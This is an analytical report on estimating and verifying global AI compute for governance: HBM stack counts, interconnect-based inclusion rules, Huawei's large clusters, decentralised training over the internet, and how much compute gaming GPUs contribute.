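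Inspectors with the three companies' shipping records could therefore calculate the maximum number of new AI chips without visiting a data centre. An H100 needs five stacks, an H200 six and a Blackwell chip eight, so a million stacks would be enough for 200,000 H100s, about 167,000 H200s or 125,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes that a chip's memory goes into its package about eight weeks before the chip is sold, so the records would also give early warning of new chips.

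Without access to those records, analysts have to work from revenue again. Epoch AI takes one supplier's HBM revenue and divides it by that supplier's share of the market:

$$\text{world HBM sales} = \frac{\text{supplier's HBM revenue}}{\text{supplier's market share}}$$

This gives a market of $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 and $11.2 billion a year later. Epoch AI then estimates how much memory each chip designer used and compares that with the size of the market. It trusts the annual totals more than the quarterly ones, because the suppliers don't report HBM revenue consistently and the market shares are estimates.

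The comparison can reveal hardware that chip sales miss. In the last quarter of 2024, the four US designers accounted for only about 64% of the HBM supply. The remaining 36%, worth $2.65 billion, was too large to dismiss as model error. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM at the time, before US controls on it took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. If most held 16 GB and cost $12–15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion, which would explain over half of the gap.

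At four stacks per chip, those 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million of Huawei's 910B chips, nearly three times as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. Not all of the stacks went to Huawei, and its newer chips use more of them. Still, a sales-based inventory did not include this capacity when the memory crossed the border, and a treaty verifier would have wanted to know about it.

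A stack count can also include chips that aren't yet in a data centre. The roughly 700,000 unsold H200s had a combined bandwidth of about 3.4 million TB/s, or 5% of the world total based on shipments. Some stacks also never become part of a working chip, because manufacturers throw away the memory when packaging fails. The count is therefore an upper limit on the compute in data centres, and it needs a separate line for stacks in storage.

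### Memory that an HBM count misses

Some AI chips don't use HBM. Groq and Cerebras built processors that kept a model's data in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for it and that both companies had to add external memory. But interest in the approach has revived, and *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes new accelerators that use larger amounts of SRAM to generate text faster.

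A hypothetical SRAM chip in Davies and colleagues' study shows how badly memory measures handle such designs. It has 0.5 GB of memory at 117 TB/s, compared with 96 GB at 4 TB/s for the study's standard HBM chip. Its weight relative to the HBM chip is:

| Measure | Weight of the SRAM chip |
|---|---|
| Computing speed | 0.5 |
| HBM, capacity or bandwidth | 0 |
| All memory, by capacity | 0.005 |
| All memory, by bandwidth | 29 |

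The last row is no more useful than the others, since it would take about 800 of these chips just to hold Llama's weights. An inventory that includes many of them should list them separately, with their computing speed, and leave them out of the memory total. They are rare enough for now that leaving them out loses little.

Chips with ordinary graphics memory are an easier problem. Nvidia's L20, another chip for the Chinese market, has 48 GB of it and no HBM, according to Guru3D. An HBM measure would give the L20 a weight of zero although it can run language models. The January export rule avoids this by counting all the DRAM that a chip reads directly, whether or not it is in the same package. A coverage figure can use the same definition. The price is that the three HBM makers' records no longer account for the whole total. (It also brings in gaming cards, unless a separate rule excludes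 them.)

New types of memory could also distort the capacity measure. Ma and Patterson recommend high-bandwidth flash, which would hold about 512 GB per stack, compared with 48 GB for HBM, and read data at a similar speed. Flash wears out when a chip writes to it often, so it could hold a model's weights but not the working data of its conversations. If chipmakers adopt it, anyone totaling gigabytes will have to count flash and HBM separately.

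Chinese production is the biggest threat to counting at the source. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that only 20–30% of this output is usable, versus about 70% at SK hynix, and that CXMT sent samples to the chip designers T-Head and Cambricon in October. At those yields, counting every stack CXMT starts would overstate its supply by a factor of three to five, so the count should include only stacks that pass testing.

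Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. But Huawei is already shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Complete records from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron wouldn't include stacks made by anyone else, so a verifier would have to count those stacks at Huawei's factories or in the finished chips.

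## Counting only chips built to be joined into large clusters

Nvidia's H100 and L40S are both data-centre GPUs, but only the H100 has ports for NVLink. If a mechanism is meant to catch the training of frontier models (the most capable of their time), an analyst might leave the L40S out of the denominator. The argument for doing so is:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly.
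2. Only chips with a scale-up interconnect can exchange it fast enough.
3. A coverage figure about frontier training should therefore leave out chips without one.

Training a large model takes many chips because it requires so much computation. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. One B200 running at half its peak speed would need more than 6,000 years to do that, while 100,000 of them would need about 23 days. Because all of those chips work on the same model, they have to keep their weights synchronised. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes the traditional method as keeping identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation. Whether the chips need a scale-up interconnect to stay synchronised depends on how developers divide the work.

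### Four ways to divide the work

Large training runs usually combine several of these methods:

- *Tensor parallelism* splits each layer of the model among several chips. Each chip gets only part of the result, so the chips have to combine their parts, usually twice per layer, before any of them can continue.
- *Expert parallelism* suits models in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to its experts and back.
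- *Pipeline parallelism* gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. A group passes its results to the next group only when it has finished all of its layers.
- *Data parallelism* gives each group a full copy of the model and different text to train on. The groups average their *gradients*, the changes they propose to the weights, once per update.

An example model has 128 layers, about 390 billion parameters and a width of 16,000, which means that 16,000 numbers represent each token between layers. Eight chips share each layer and eight such groups form a pipeline, so one copy of the model uses 64 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 5,000 trillion operations a second, about the same as a B200 in a GB200 system, and runs at half that speed.

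For tensor parallelism, let *n* be the number of chips sharing a layer, *h* the width, *T* the number of tokens, *R* a chip's achieved speed and *B* the bandwidth of its link in one direction. If each number takes two bytes, the times for one layer are about:

$$t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{24h^2T}{nR} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{\text{send}} = \frac{8hT(n-1)}{nB}$$

With 10,000 tokens, each chip computes for 3.1 milliseconds and sends 1.1 GB. Sending that data takes 1.2 milliseconds over NVLink at 900 GB/s, but 11 milliseconds over the B300's 100 GB/s scale-out network. The next table makes the same comparison for all four methods. Its last column uses 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

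| Method | Each chip sends | Computing time | Sending over NVLink | Over the scale-out network | Over home internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, per layer | 1.1 GB | 3.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 11 ms | 2.5 minutes |
| Expert, per layer | 2.2 GB | 2.7 ms | 2.5 ms | 22 ms | 5 minutes |
| Pipeline, per 16 layers | 0.3 GB | 49 ms | 0.4 ms | 3 ms | 43 seconds |
| Data, per update | 25 GB | 1.5 s | 0.03 s | 0.25 s | 55 minutes |

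(The expert row assumes a different model, with a width of 7,000, in which each token visits 8 experts of 42 million parameters each. The data row assumes that each copy of the model processes 100,000 tokens per update.)

If chips can't compute and send at the same time, a tensor-parallel group computes 71% of the time when connected by NVLink and 22% when connected by the scale-out network. Real systems do better because good software overlaps the two. But over the scale-out network, sending takes 11 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 3, so the chips would still spend most of the time waiting. Pipeline and data parallelism work well over the scale-out network, with chips computing about 94% of the time for pipeline parallelism and 86% for data parallelism.

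So the second step of the argument holds for tensor and expert parallelism but not for pipeline and data parallelism. Developers normally keep tensor and expert traffic on the scale-up interconnect and send the rest over the scale-out network. A developer could train without any scale-up interconnect by using only pipeline and data parallelism, but would have fewer ways to fit a very large model onto the chips and keep them all busy.

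Dividing one formula by the other shows what determines the delay in tensor parallelism:

$$\frac{t_{\text{send}}}{t_{\text{compute}}} = \frac{(n-1)R}{3hB}$$

The number of tokens cancels out, so larger batches don't help. Using a wider model does, as does using slower chips, because they can work with a slower link.

### Three versions of the rule

A *fast domain* is a group of chips that share a scale-up interconnect. A rule for the denominator could admit:

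- any chip with a scale-up link
- chips whose link has at least a certain bandwidth, such as 400 GB/s
- chips in a fast domain of at least a certain size, such as 64 chips.

This table applies each version to the main chips. The link speeds are rounded figures for one direction.

| Chip and system | Chips in one fast domain | Link speed per chip | Any link | 400 GB/s | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
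| Nvidia A100 server | 8 | 300 GB/s | In | Out | Out |
| Nvidia H100, H200 or H20 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | In | In | Out |
| AMD MI300X server | 8 | 450 GB/s | In | In | Out |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | In | In | Out |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 in an NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | In | In | In |
| Google TPU v5e pod | 256 | 200 GB/s | In | Out | In |
| Google TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | In | In | In |
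| Amazon Trainium2 | 16 or 64 | 640 GB/s | In | In | Only in the 64-chip system |
| Huawei 910B server | 8 | 200 GB/s | In | Out | Out |
| Huawei 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 350 GB/s | In | Out | In |
| Nvidia L4, L20 or L40S | 1 | None | Out | Out | Out |

Nvidia's datasheets list the H100's link bandwidth as 900 GB/s, which is the sum of both directions. Comparing that with a one-way figure for another chip would overstate the H100's bandwidth by a factor of two.

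The any-link rule removes almost nothing from an inventory of flagship accelerators, since every flagship in the table passes. Epoch AI's inventory already leaves out the L40 and consumer GPUs, so applying the rule to it would barely change any coverage figure. The rule mainly excludes inference cards such as the L4, along with most workstation and gaming GPUs. These communicate through PCIe, the standard slot for expansion cards. NVLink on the H100 has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, according to Longterm Wiki. (Some older gaming cards, including Nvidia's RTX 3090, have a connector that joins two of them, so the rule needs a minimum of perhaps four or eight chips to keep them out.)

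The stricter versions can change the answer completely. In Epoch AI's figures for 2024, Nvidia sold about 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 950,000 H20s, and Google received 1.45 million TPU v5e chips. Suppose these were the only chips in the world and a mechanism covered every H100 and H200. Its coverage by computing speed would be:

- 86% under the any-link rule
- 95% with a minimum of 400 GB/s, which removes the TPUs
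- 0% with a minimum domain of 64 chips, which removes everything except the TPUs.

The last figure is useless for questions about frontier training. Most of the largest publicly documented GPU clusters still ran on Hopper chips in December 2025, and these chips normally come in domains of eight. Clusters of eight-chip servers have trained frontier models because the scale-out network can carry the pipeline-parallel and data-parallel traffic between servers.

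A chip's domain size depends on the system it is used in. The same B200 can go into an eight-chip server or a 72-chip rack, and sales figures by chip model don't show which. Huawei's range is wider. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a card with one Ascend 950PR chip that customers can use alone or link in groups of two or four, and a server design that scales to 1,024 Ascend chips in one system. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up about 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei produces in 2026, so about half of that output could fall on either side of a size limit, depending on how customers use the chips.

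The number of chips in a domain also doesn't show how they are wired. In an NVL72 rack, every chip can reach every other through switches, while in a TPU pod each chip connects directly only to its neighbours. A pod of 9,216 TPUs is a very large domain, but data may have to pass through many chips to cross it.

The 400 GB/s bandwidth minimum admits the H20 but excludes Huawei's 910C, which computes about five times as fast. Dividing a chip's link bandwidth by its computing speed would be fairer, because slower chips need less bandwidth. The H100 and 910C each have about 0.23 GB/s of link bandwidth for every trillion operations per second, and the B200 has 0.18. The L40S has only about 0.04, even if its PCIe slot counts as a link. A minimum of 0.1 would exclude the L40S and admit the other three, but it would sort the chips in the table exactly as the any-link rule does, and that rule is much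 simpler to apply.

The any-link rule therefore seems the best of the three for a figure about frontier training. The fast domain's size is still worth recording in the inventory as a breakdown, but not as a test for inclusion. Whichever rule the analyst uses, they should list the excluded chips on a separate line, because dropping uncovered chips raises the coverage figure even though governance hasn't changed.

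### Huawei's larger domains

Huawei can't match Nvidia chip for chip, so it joins more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips in one fast domain. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that the system fills 16 racks and uses 6,912 optical modules to let all the chips communicate directly. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the domain has about 290 H100e of computing speed, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip rack. However, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system delivers 2.6 times less computing per watt than Nvidia's rack.

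The formula for tensor parallelism shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. If every chip achieves half its peak speed, eight B200s spend about 0.4 times as long sending as computing. For eight 910Cs the ratio is only 0.3, because they fall further behind the B200 in arithmetic speed than in link speed. But it takes about 26 of the 910Cs to match the total speed of eight B200s, and a group that size would spend 1.1 times as long sending as computing. Epoch AI likewise says that as clusters grow to tens of thousands of chips, communication takes up more of the time and the chips achieve less of their peak speed.

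Newer Huawei systems are even larger. In October 2026 the company showed an Ascend 950 design that can join up to 8,192 chips, although the version it planned to demonstrate had 1,024, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). Each Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so the full system would have roughly 4,100 H100e in one fast domain. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes Atlas systems with 15,488 chips. But announced sizes aren't evidence of working clusters. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute* names Huawei, Sugon and Kunlunxin as the leading Chinese suppliers that have deployed such systems at scale, and finds many others still at the prototype or small-trial stage.

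Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus provides a test of the rules on a real site. Cottier and Bye found Huawei documents indicating that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. If all of its roughly 105,000 910Cs are in 384-chip systems, it has about 270 fast domains. The different rules treat it very differently:

- The any-link rule includes all 81,000 H100e.
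- A minimum of 400 GB/s excludes the whole site.
- A minimum domain of 64 chips includes the 910Cs and excludes the 8,000 older 910Bs, if those are in ordinary servers.

A rule that excludes Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, would be hard to defend in a treaty negotiation. The site is near the scale of a frontier training effort in early 2025, which O'Gara and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. It is far from today's frontier, though, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its current computing capacity. The satellite images also can't show whether the site is training a single large model or running thousands of smaller jobs.

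Developers provide better evidence that slower chips can train large models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, a smaller cluster of about 1,000 910C chips was used to further train DeepSeek's existing model. That took much less computing than training the model from scratch, but the chips still had to hold and update all of its weights.

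DeepSeek plans a larger cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The chips would total about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has today.

These cases support the view that links between chips matter, since Huawei spends so much money and electricity on them. They also show why a rule about clusters shouldn't set a high minimum speed for each chip. The effect on a world total is small for now, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. But Huawei's chips could make up most of the compute that matters to a verifier concerned with China.

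### Training over slow links

Developers who train models over the ordinary internet pose the more direct challenge. Such training is impractical without special methods. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections would take about 5,000 years if participants exchanged full gradients after every batch.

A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each participant train its own copy of the model for many steps before they synchronise. Its developers found that participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so matching a centralised run takes 1.5 times as many operations. If the same penalty applies to each further eightfold increase, the multiplier for *n* participants is:

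$$1.5^{\log_8 n}$$

That gives a factor of about 2.3 for 70 participants and 6 for 10,000. This is a rough extrapolation, but even a factor of 6 wouldn't stop a determined group with enough spare chips.

The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, combined this approach with heavy compression. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time and then exchanged only the most important changes, compressed more than 146-fold, according to *Covenant-72B* (2026). Together, the two methods cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000. Each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), so communication was less than 6% of the total time.

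TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports that Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with more than 70 participants. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Among completed training runs over the internet with enough public data for this calculation, it is the largest. Nous Research's Consilience 40B may have used slightly more, and Epoch AI put it and two other runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations.

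Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but almost certainly took less computing to train. It was trained on 48 A100s at five US sites, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. Those chips would need a year at their full 16-bit speed to match the computing used for Covenant-72B. 0G acknowledges in *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* that its even larger model, with 107 billion parameters, came from a short test on a simulated slow network.

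Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute that training Grok 4 did. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued since July 2025, the largest runs in December 2026 use about 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

Covenant-72B doesn't undermine the any-link rule, because each participant had to supply eight B200s linked by NVLink. The slow connections only joined groups of chips that already pass the rule. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo similarly joins distant data centres, each with its own fast links. Such methods are a good reason not to require that chips sit in one large cluster, since a developer could assemble a frontier run from many smaller sites.

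The better test is training on chips that don't use a scale-up link at all. Several teams have done this:

- *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained it on 500 billion tokens, mostly with consumer GPUs.
- *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate L40S cards.
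- Orion-100B used its A100s singly, although that chip has NVLink ports. It ran at about 65% of the speed of centralised training.

Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, at an average of 7.5 quadrillion a second, which is less than the combined peak speed of four H100s. Grok 4's training run was around 20,000 times larger, so it is still reasonable to exclude consumer GPUs from a figure about frontier training.

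Larger models could make the exclusion harder to justify. Each participant in *Agora* held only part of the model and passed results along a pipeline. Holding only part let them use cards with little memory. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that pipeline parallelism needs less communication relative to computing as models grow. If a model's width doubles, the data between layers doubles but the arithmetic in each layer quadruples. Pluralis has found ways to shrink that data up to 100-fold. In the earlier example, a 100-fold reduction would cut the time to send one batch over home internet from 43 seconds to less than half a second.

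Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, and that gathering enough chips is the harder part. It uses Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, as a comparison. At its peak speed, the protein-simulation project could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training total. Epoch AI also found that internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest such run would have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B fell far short.

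Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, weakens the argument in another way. Much of the work is generating attempts at the tasks, and separate groups of chips can do this with little communication between them. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used four times as much computing for generating attempts as for updating the model. As more of frontier training takes this form, less of it needs every chip to stay in step. (Each group still needs enough memory to run the model, so large models may need fast links within a group.)

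Whether the filter is suitable also depends on the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to cause the most trouble for limits on cluster size and for reports about what a cluster is running. If a mechanism lets chips communicate freely only within fixed groups, developers could train a copy of the model in each group and send compressed updates between them. Decentralised training matters less for location checks and licences, which apply to each chip separately. Analysts estimating coverage for a limit on cluster size should therefore reconsider the filter sooner than those studying other mechanisms. A sensible time to do so would be when a training run on chips without scale-up links comes within a factor of 100 of the frontier.

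## Whether to include gaming and other consumer GPUs

The any-link rule excludes nearly all gaming cards from a coverage figure about frontier training. But many mechanisms target other uses of AI, and gaming cards sell in large numbers. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 44.28 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2025, according to Barrientos's *Nvidia Claims 94% of Desktop GPU Sales*. That is more than twice the number of AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped in total by late 2025.

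### How much computing speed the cards add

This table lists some common Nvidia cards, with dense 8-bit rates and US launch prices:

| Card | Memory | 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | H100e | Launch price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | 102 | 0.05 | $329 | $6,400 |
| RTX 4060 | 8 GB | 121 | 0.06 | $299 | $4,900 |
| RTX 5060 | 8 GB | 154 | 0.08 | $299 | $3,800 |
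| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 247 | 0.12 | $549 | $4,400 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 450 | 0.23 | $999 | $4,400 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 838 | 0.42 | $1,999 | $4,700 |

Nvidia's advertised figures for the RTX 50 series, such as 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090, are for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. An analyst who used them would overstate the cards' total computing power fourfold.

Jon Peddie Research doesn't publish sales by model, so the average speed of a card sold in 2025 is a matter of judgement:

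- The low case treats every card as an RTX 4060. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Dominates AIB GPU Market With 92% Share In Q1 2025*, reports that the RTX 3060 and 4060 were the most popular cards in a May 2025 survey of users of Steam, an online games shop. But that survey describes the cards people own, and many of those are years old.
- The middle case treats every card as an RTX 5070.
- The high case works from prices. Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, puts the market at $8.8 billion for 12.0 million cards in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 per card. Most RTX 50 cards cost about $4,400 per H100e, so $730 buys about 0.17 H100e. This is probably too high, because many buyers paid more than the launch price.

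All three cases count AMD and Intel cards, about 6% of the total, as being as fast as Nvidia's. They leave out laptops and may include some workstation cards. They count each card's peak speed, whether or not anyone runs AI on it. For comparison, dedicated AI chips added about 13.3 million H100e in 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

| Case | H100e per card | Total H100e | Share of the combined total | Coverage figure if a mechanism reached every dedicated AI chip sold that year |
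|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06 | 2.7 million | 17% | 83% |
| Middle | 0.12 | 5.5 million | 29% | 71% |
| High | 0.17 | 7.4 million | 36% | 64% |

The number of cards in use is harder to estimate. Peddie forecast in 2025 that 152 million would be in use by 2029, while *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives a forecast of 193 million by 2030. If 150 million cards are in use today and the average one is as fast as an RTX 3060, their combined compute is 7.7 million H100e. Adding that to the 20 million H100e of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would lower a 30% coverage figure to 22%.

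Gaming cards make up a smaller share of added compute each year. About 35 million shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, including 11.2 million in the third (Peddie 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's cards will add about 5.8 million H100e. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that AI chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, gaming cards would make up about 15% of the compute added in 2026, half their share in 2025.

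Peddie now forecasts only 33.6 million cards for 2028. Even if the average card were twice as fast by then, they would add about 8 million H100e, compared with roughly 200 million from AI chips if the 2.5-fold growth continues. (The forecasts change a lot, however. In the previous quarter's report, Peddie expected shipments to fall by 2.5% a year, and now expects 9.1%.)

### Whether revenue justifies leaving them out

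Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its inventory, even though some AI practitioners use them, and Nvidia's revenue seems to support that choice. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, data-centre products brought in 89.8% of Nvidia's revenue and gaming 7.5%, or $4.3 billion, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia*. If revenue were a good guide to computing speed, leaving out gaming cards would hardly affect a coverage figure.

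But gaming cards' share of Nvidia's revenue understates their share of the computing speed it sells. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's table lists about 2.4 million H100e of Nvidia AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about 11.3 million of the 12.0 million gaming cards shipped that quarter, or 1.4 million H100e in the middle case. Gaming cards therefore provided about 37% of the computing speed Nvidia sold (23% in the low case and 44% in the high case), which is three to six times their share of revenue. Epoch AI's Blackwell count may be about 15% too low, but correcting for this would only reduce the middle figure to 34%.

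Price explains much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $37,000, which is about $14,600 per H100e, more than three times the price per H100e of an RTX 5070. Nvidia also receives only part of a gaming card's price, because other companies build most of the cards. Its data-centre revenue, meanwhile, includes networking equipment that does no AI arithmetic.

A weaker version of the revenue argument still holds. AI companies could buy the same peak speed for much less by choosing gaming cards, and they mostly don't, which suggests that an operation on a B200 is worth more to them. But Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers prohibits data-centre use, so some buyers pay the higher price because they have no legal alternative. A low price also isn't enough reason to leave a chip out of the denominator. Nobody would exclude TPUs, yet Google pays about $4,400 per H100e for its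 TPU v6e, by Epoch AI's estimates, the same as a gamer pays per H100e for an RTX 5070.

The revenue test is also getting harder to repeat, because in 2026 Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately and moved it into a division called Edge Computing. That division includes workstations, robotics and cars as well as PCs and games consoles, as Nvidia's finance chief explains in PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming*. It brought in $6.4 billion in one quarter, compared with $75.2 billion for data centres, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI*.

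### What separates gaming cards from accelerators

The strongest case for excluding gaming cards is that most of their speed is hard to use for AI. Several differences contribute to this.

**Memory.** Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory, which is slower than HBM, but they have enough bandwidth for their computing speed. An RTX 5070 reads 672 GB/s, a fifth of the H100's rate, although it has only an eighth of the H100's computing speed. The problem is how little memory each card has. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 35 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, more than any current gaming card holds. AI demand could keep capacity low. Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, describes AI infrastructure taking a growing share of memory production, and thinks card makers may stop increasing memory for a while.

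Nvidia's recent gaming cards run 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at half speed when they add up the results in 32 bits, as training often requires. The H100 doesn't slow down when it does this.

**Links.** Current gaming cards have no scale-up interconnect, so they exchange data too slowly for tensor or expert parallelism in a large training run.

The licence's ban on data-centre use deters companies that have contracts and reputations to protect, but it wouldn't deter someone who was already hiding chips from a treaty inspector.

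Millions of people own consumer GPUs. Most of them have no interest in AI, and they may want to use their computers for something else.

An analyst can turn each difference into a discount factor, but the factors depend on what the GPUs are used for. The next table starts from the middle total of 5.5 million H100e and compares a volunteer network that trains a model over the internet with people who run models on their own computers.

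| Difference | Volunteer training: factor | H100e left | Running a model at home: factor | H100e left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of at least 16 GB | 0.4 | 2.2 million | 0.4 | 2.2 million |
| Half-speed arithmetic | 0.5 | 1.1 million | 1 | 2.2 million |
| Slow links | 1/6 | 180,000 | 1 | 2.2 million |
| Licence | 1 | 180,000 | 1 | 2.2 million |
| Owners who take part | 0.001 | 180 | 0.05 | 110,000 |
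| Time spent on AI | 1/3 | 60 | 1/24 | 4,600 |

The memory factor is based on the assumption that a quarter of the cards have at least 16 GB and that these cards provide 40% of the combined speed. If one in a thousand of their owners joined, the network would have about 11,000 members. The links factor comes from the earlier estimate that training over the internet with 10,000 participants needs six times as many operations. The last two rows are guesses.

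The only real project to compare with the volunteer column is Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained mostly on consumer GPUs. They averaged about 0.01 H100e each. The table's figures work out to about half that, so its guesses seem to be the right order of magnitude for that kind of network.

The first three rows describe hardware, while the last two describe what owners choose to do with it, which could change without anyone buying a new card. A treaty verifier who wants to know what the cards could do should therefore use only the first three rows. An analyst estimating how much AI work the cards do today should use all five.

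Neither column fits the case of a single buyer who stockpiles cards, because that buyer would need only a small share of the world's total. About 236,000 RTX 5090s, or about half a per cent of one year's card shipments, would match the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, the typical scale of a frontier training effort in early 2025. PCGamesN reports that the card sells for over $4,000, so the purchase would cost nearly $1 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the H100s at Epoch AI's price. The cards alone could draw 136 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. They would also train a frontier model much more slowly than the H100s, because the links between them are slower and they do the arithmetic used in training at half speed, but they could still run many copies of smaller models.

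### What people use them for

The best-documented uses are small:

- *Running open-weight models*, whose developers let anyone download them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025, to run in 16 GB of memory. An RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with some room left for the conversation. Its bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s would then allow at most about 70 tokens a second for one user, if the model uses every parameter for each token.
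- *Fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new data. A 2023 method called QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a model with 33 billion parameters on one 24 GB gaming card in less than 12 hours.
- *Small research clusters*. Eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB of memory and the peak speed of about 3.4 H100s. The 16 L40S cards on which researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters had a combined speed of about 6 H100e. Like gaming cards, they have no NVLink, so about 14 RTX 5090s could probably have done the same work.
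- *Volunteer networks*, such as the one that trained Pluralis-8B.

Nobody seems to have measured how many gaming cards people use in these ways. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists planned benchmarks for consumer workstations and portable devices that run open models. These would measure how well such machines perform, but not how many of them run AI.

### Workstation cards, desktops, laptops and phones

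Workstation cards are the closest to accelerators. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 96 GB of memory, more than an H100, and about 0.5 H100e of computing speed. It has no NVLink, but Nvidia also sells a server version, so the same chip may be in a desktop computer or a data centre. An estimate of inference compute should include workstation cards on their own line. If it also includes the gaming estimate, the analyst should check that the card shipments used for that estimate don't already count workstation cards.

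Unified-memory desktops share one large pool of memory between the main processor and the GPU, so they can hold very large models, but they run them slowly. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits. Its memory bandwidth is 819 GB/s, so it could generate only about two tokens a second. It counts as more than six H100s by memory capacity but only about a quarter of one by bandwidth. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB, but only about 0.13 H100e of computing speed and a twelfth of the H100's bandwidth. Bandwidth is the safer measure for these machines unless the concern is whether someone can run a particular model at all.

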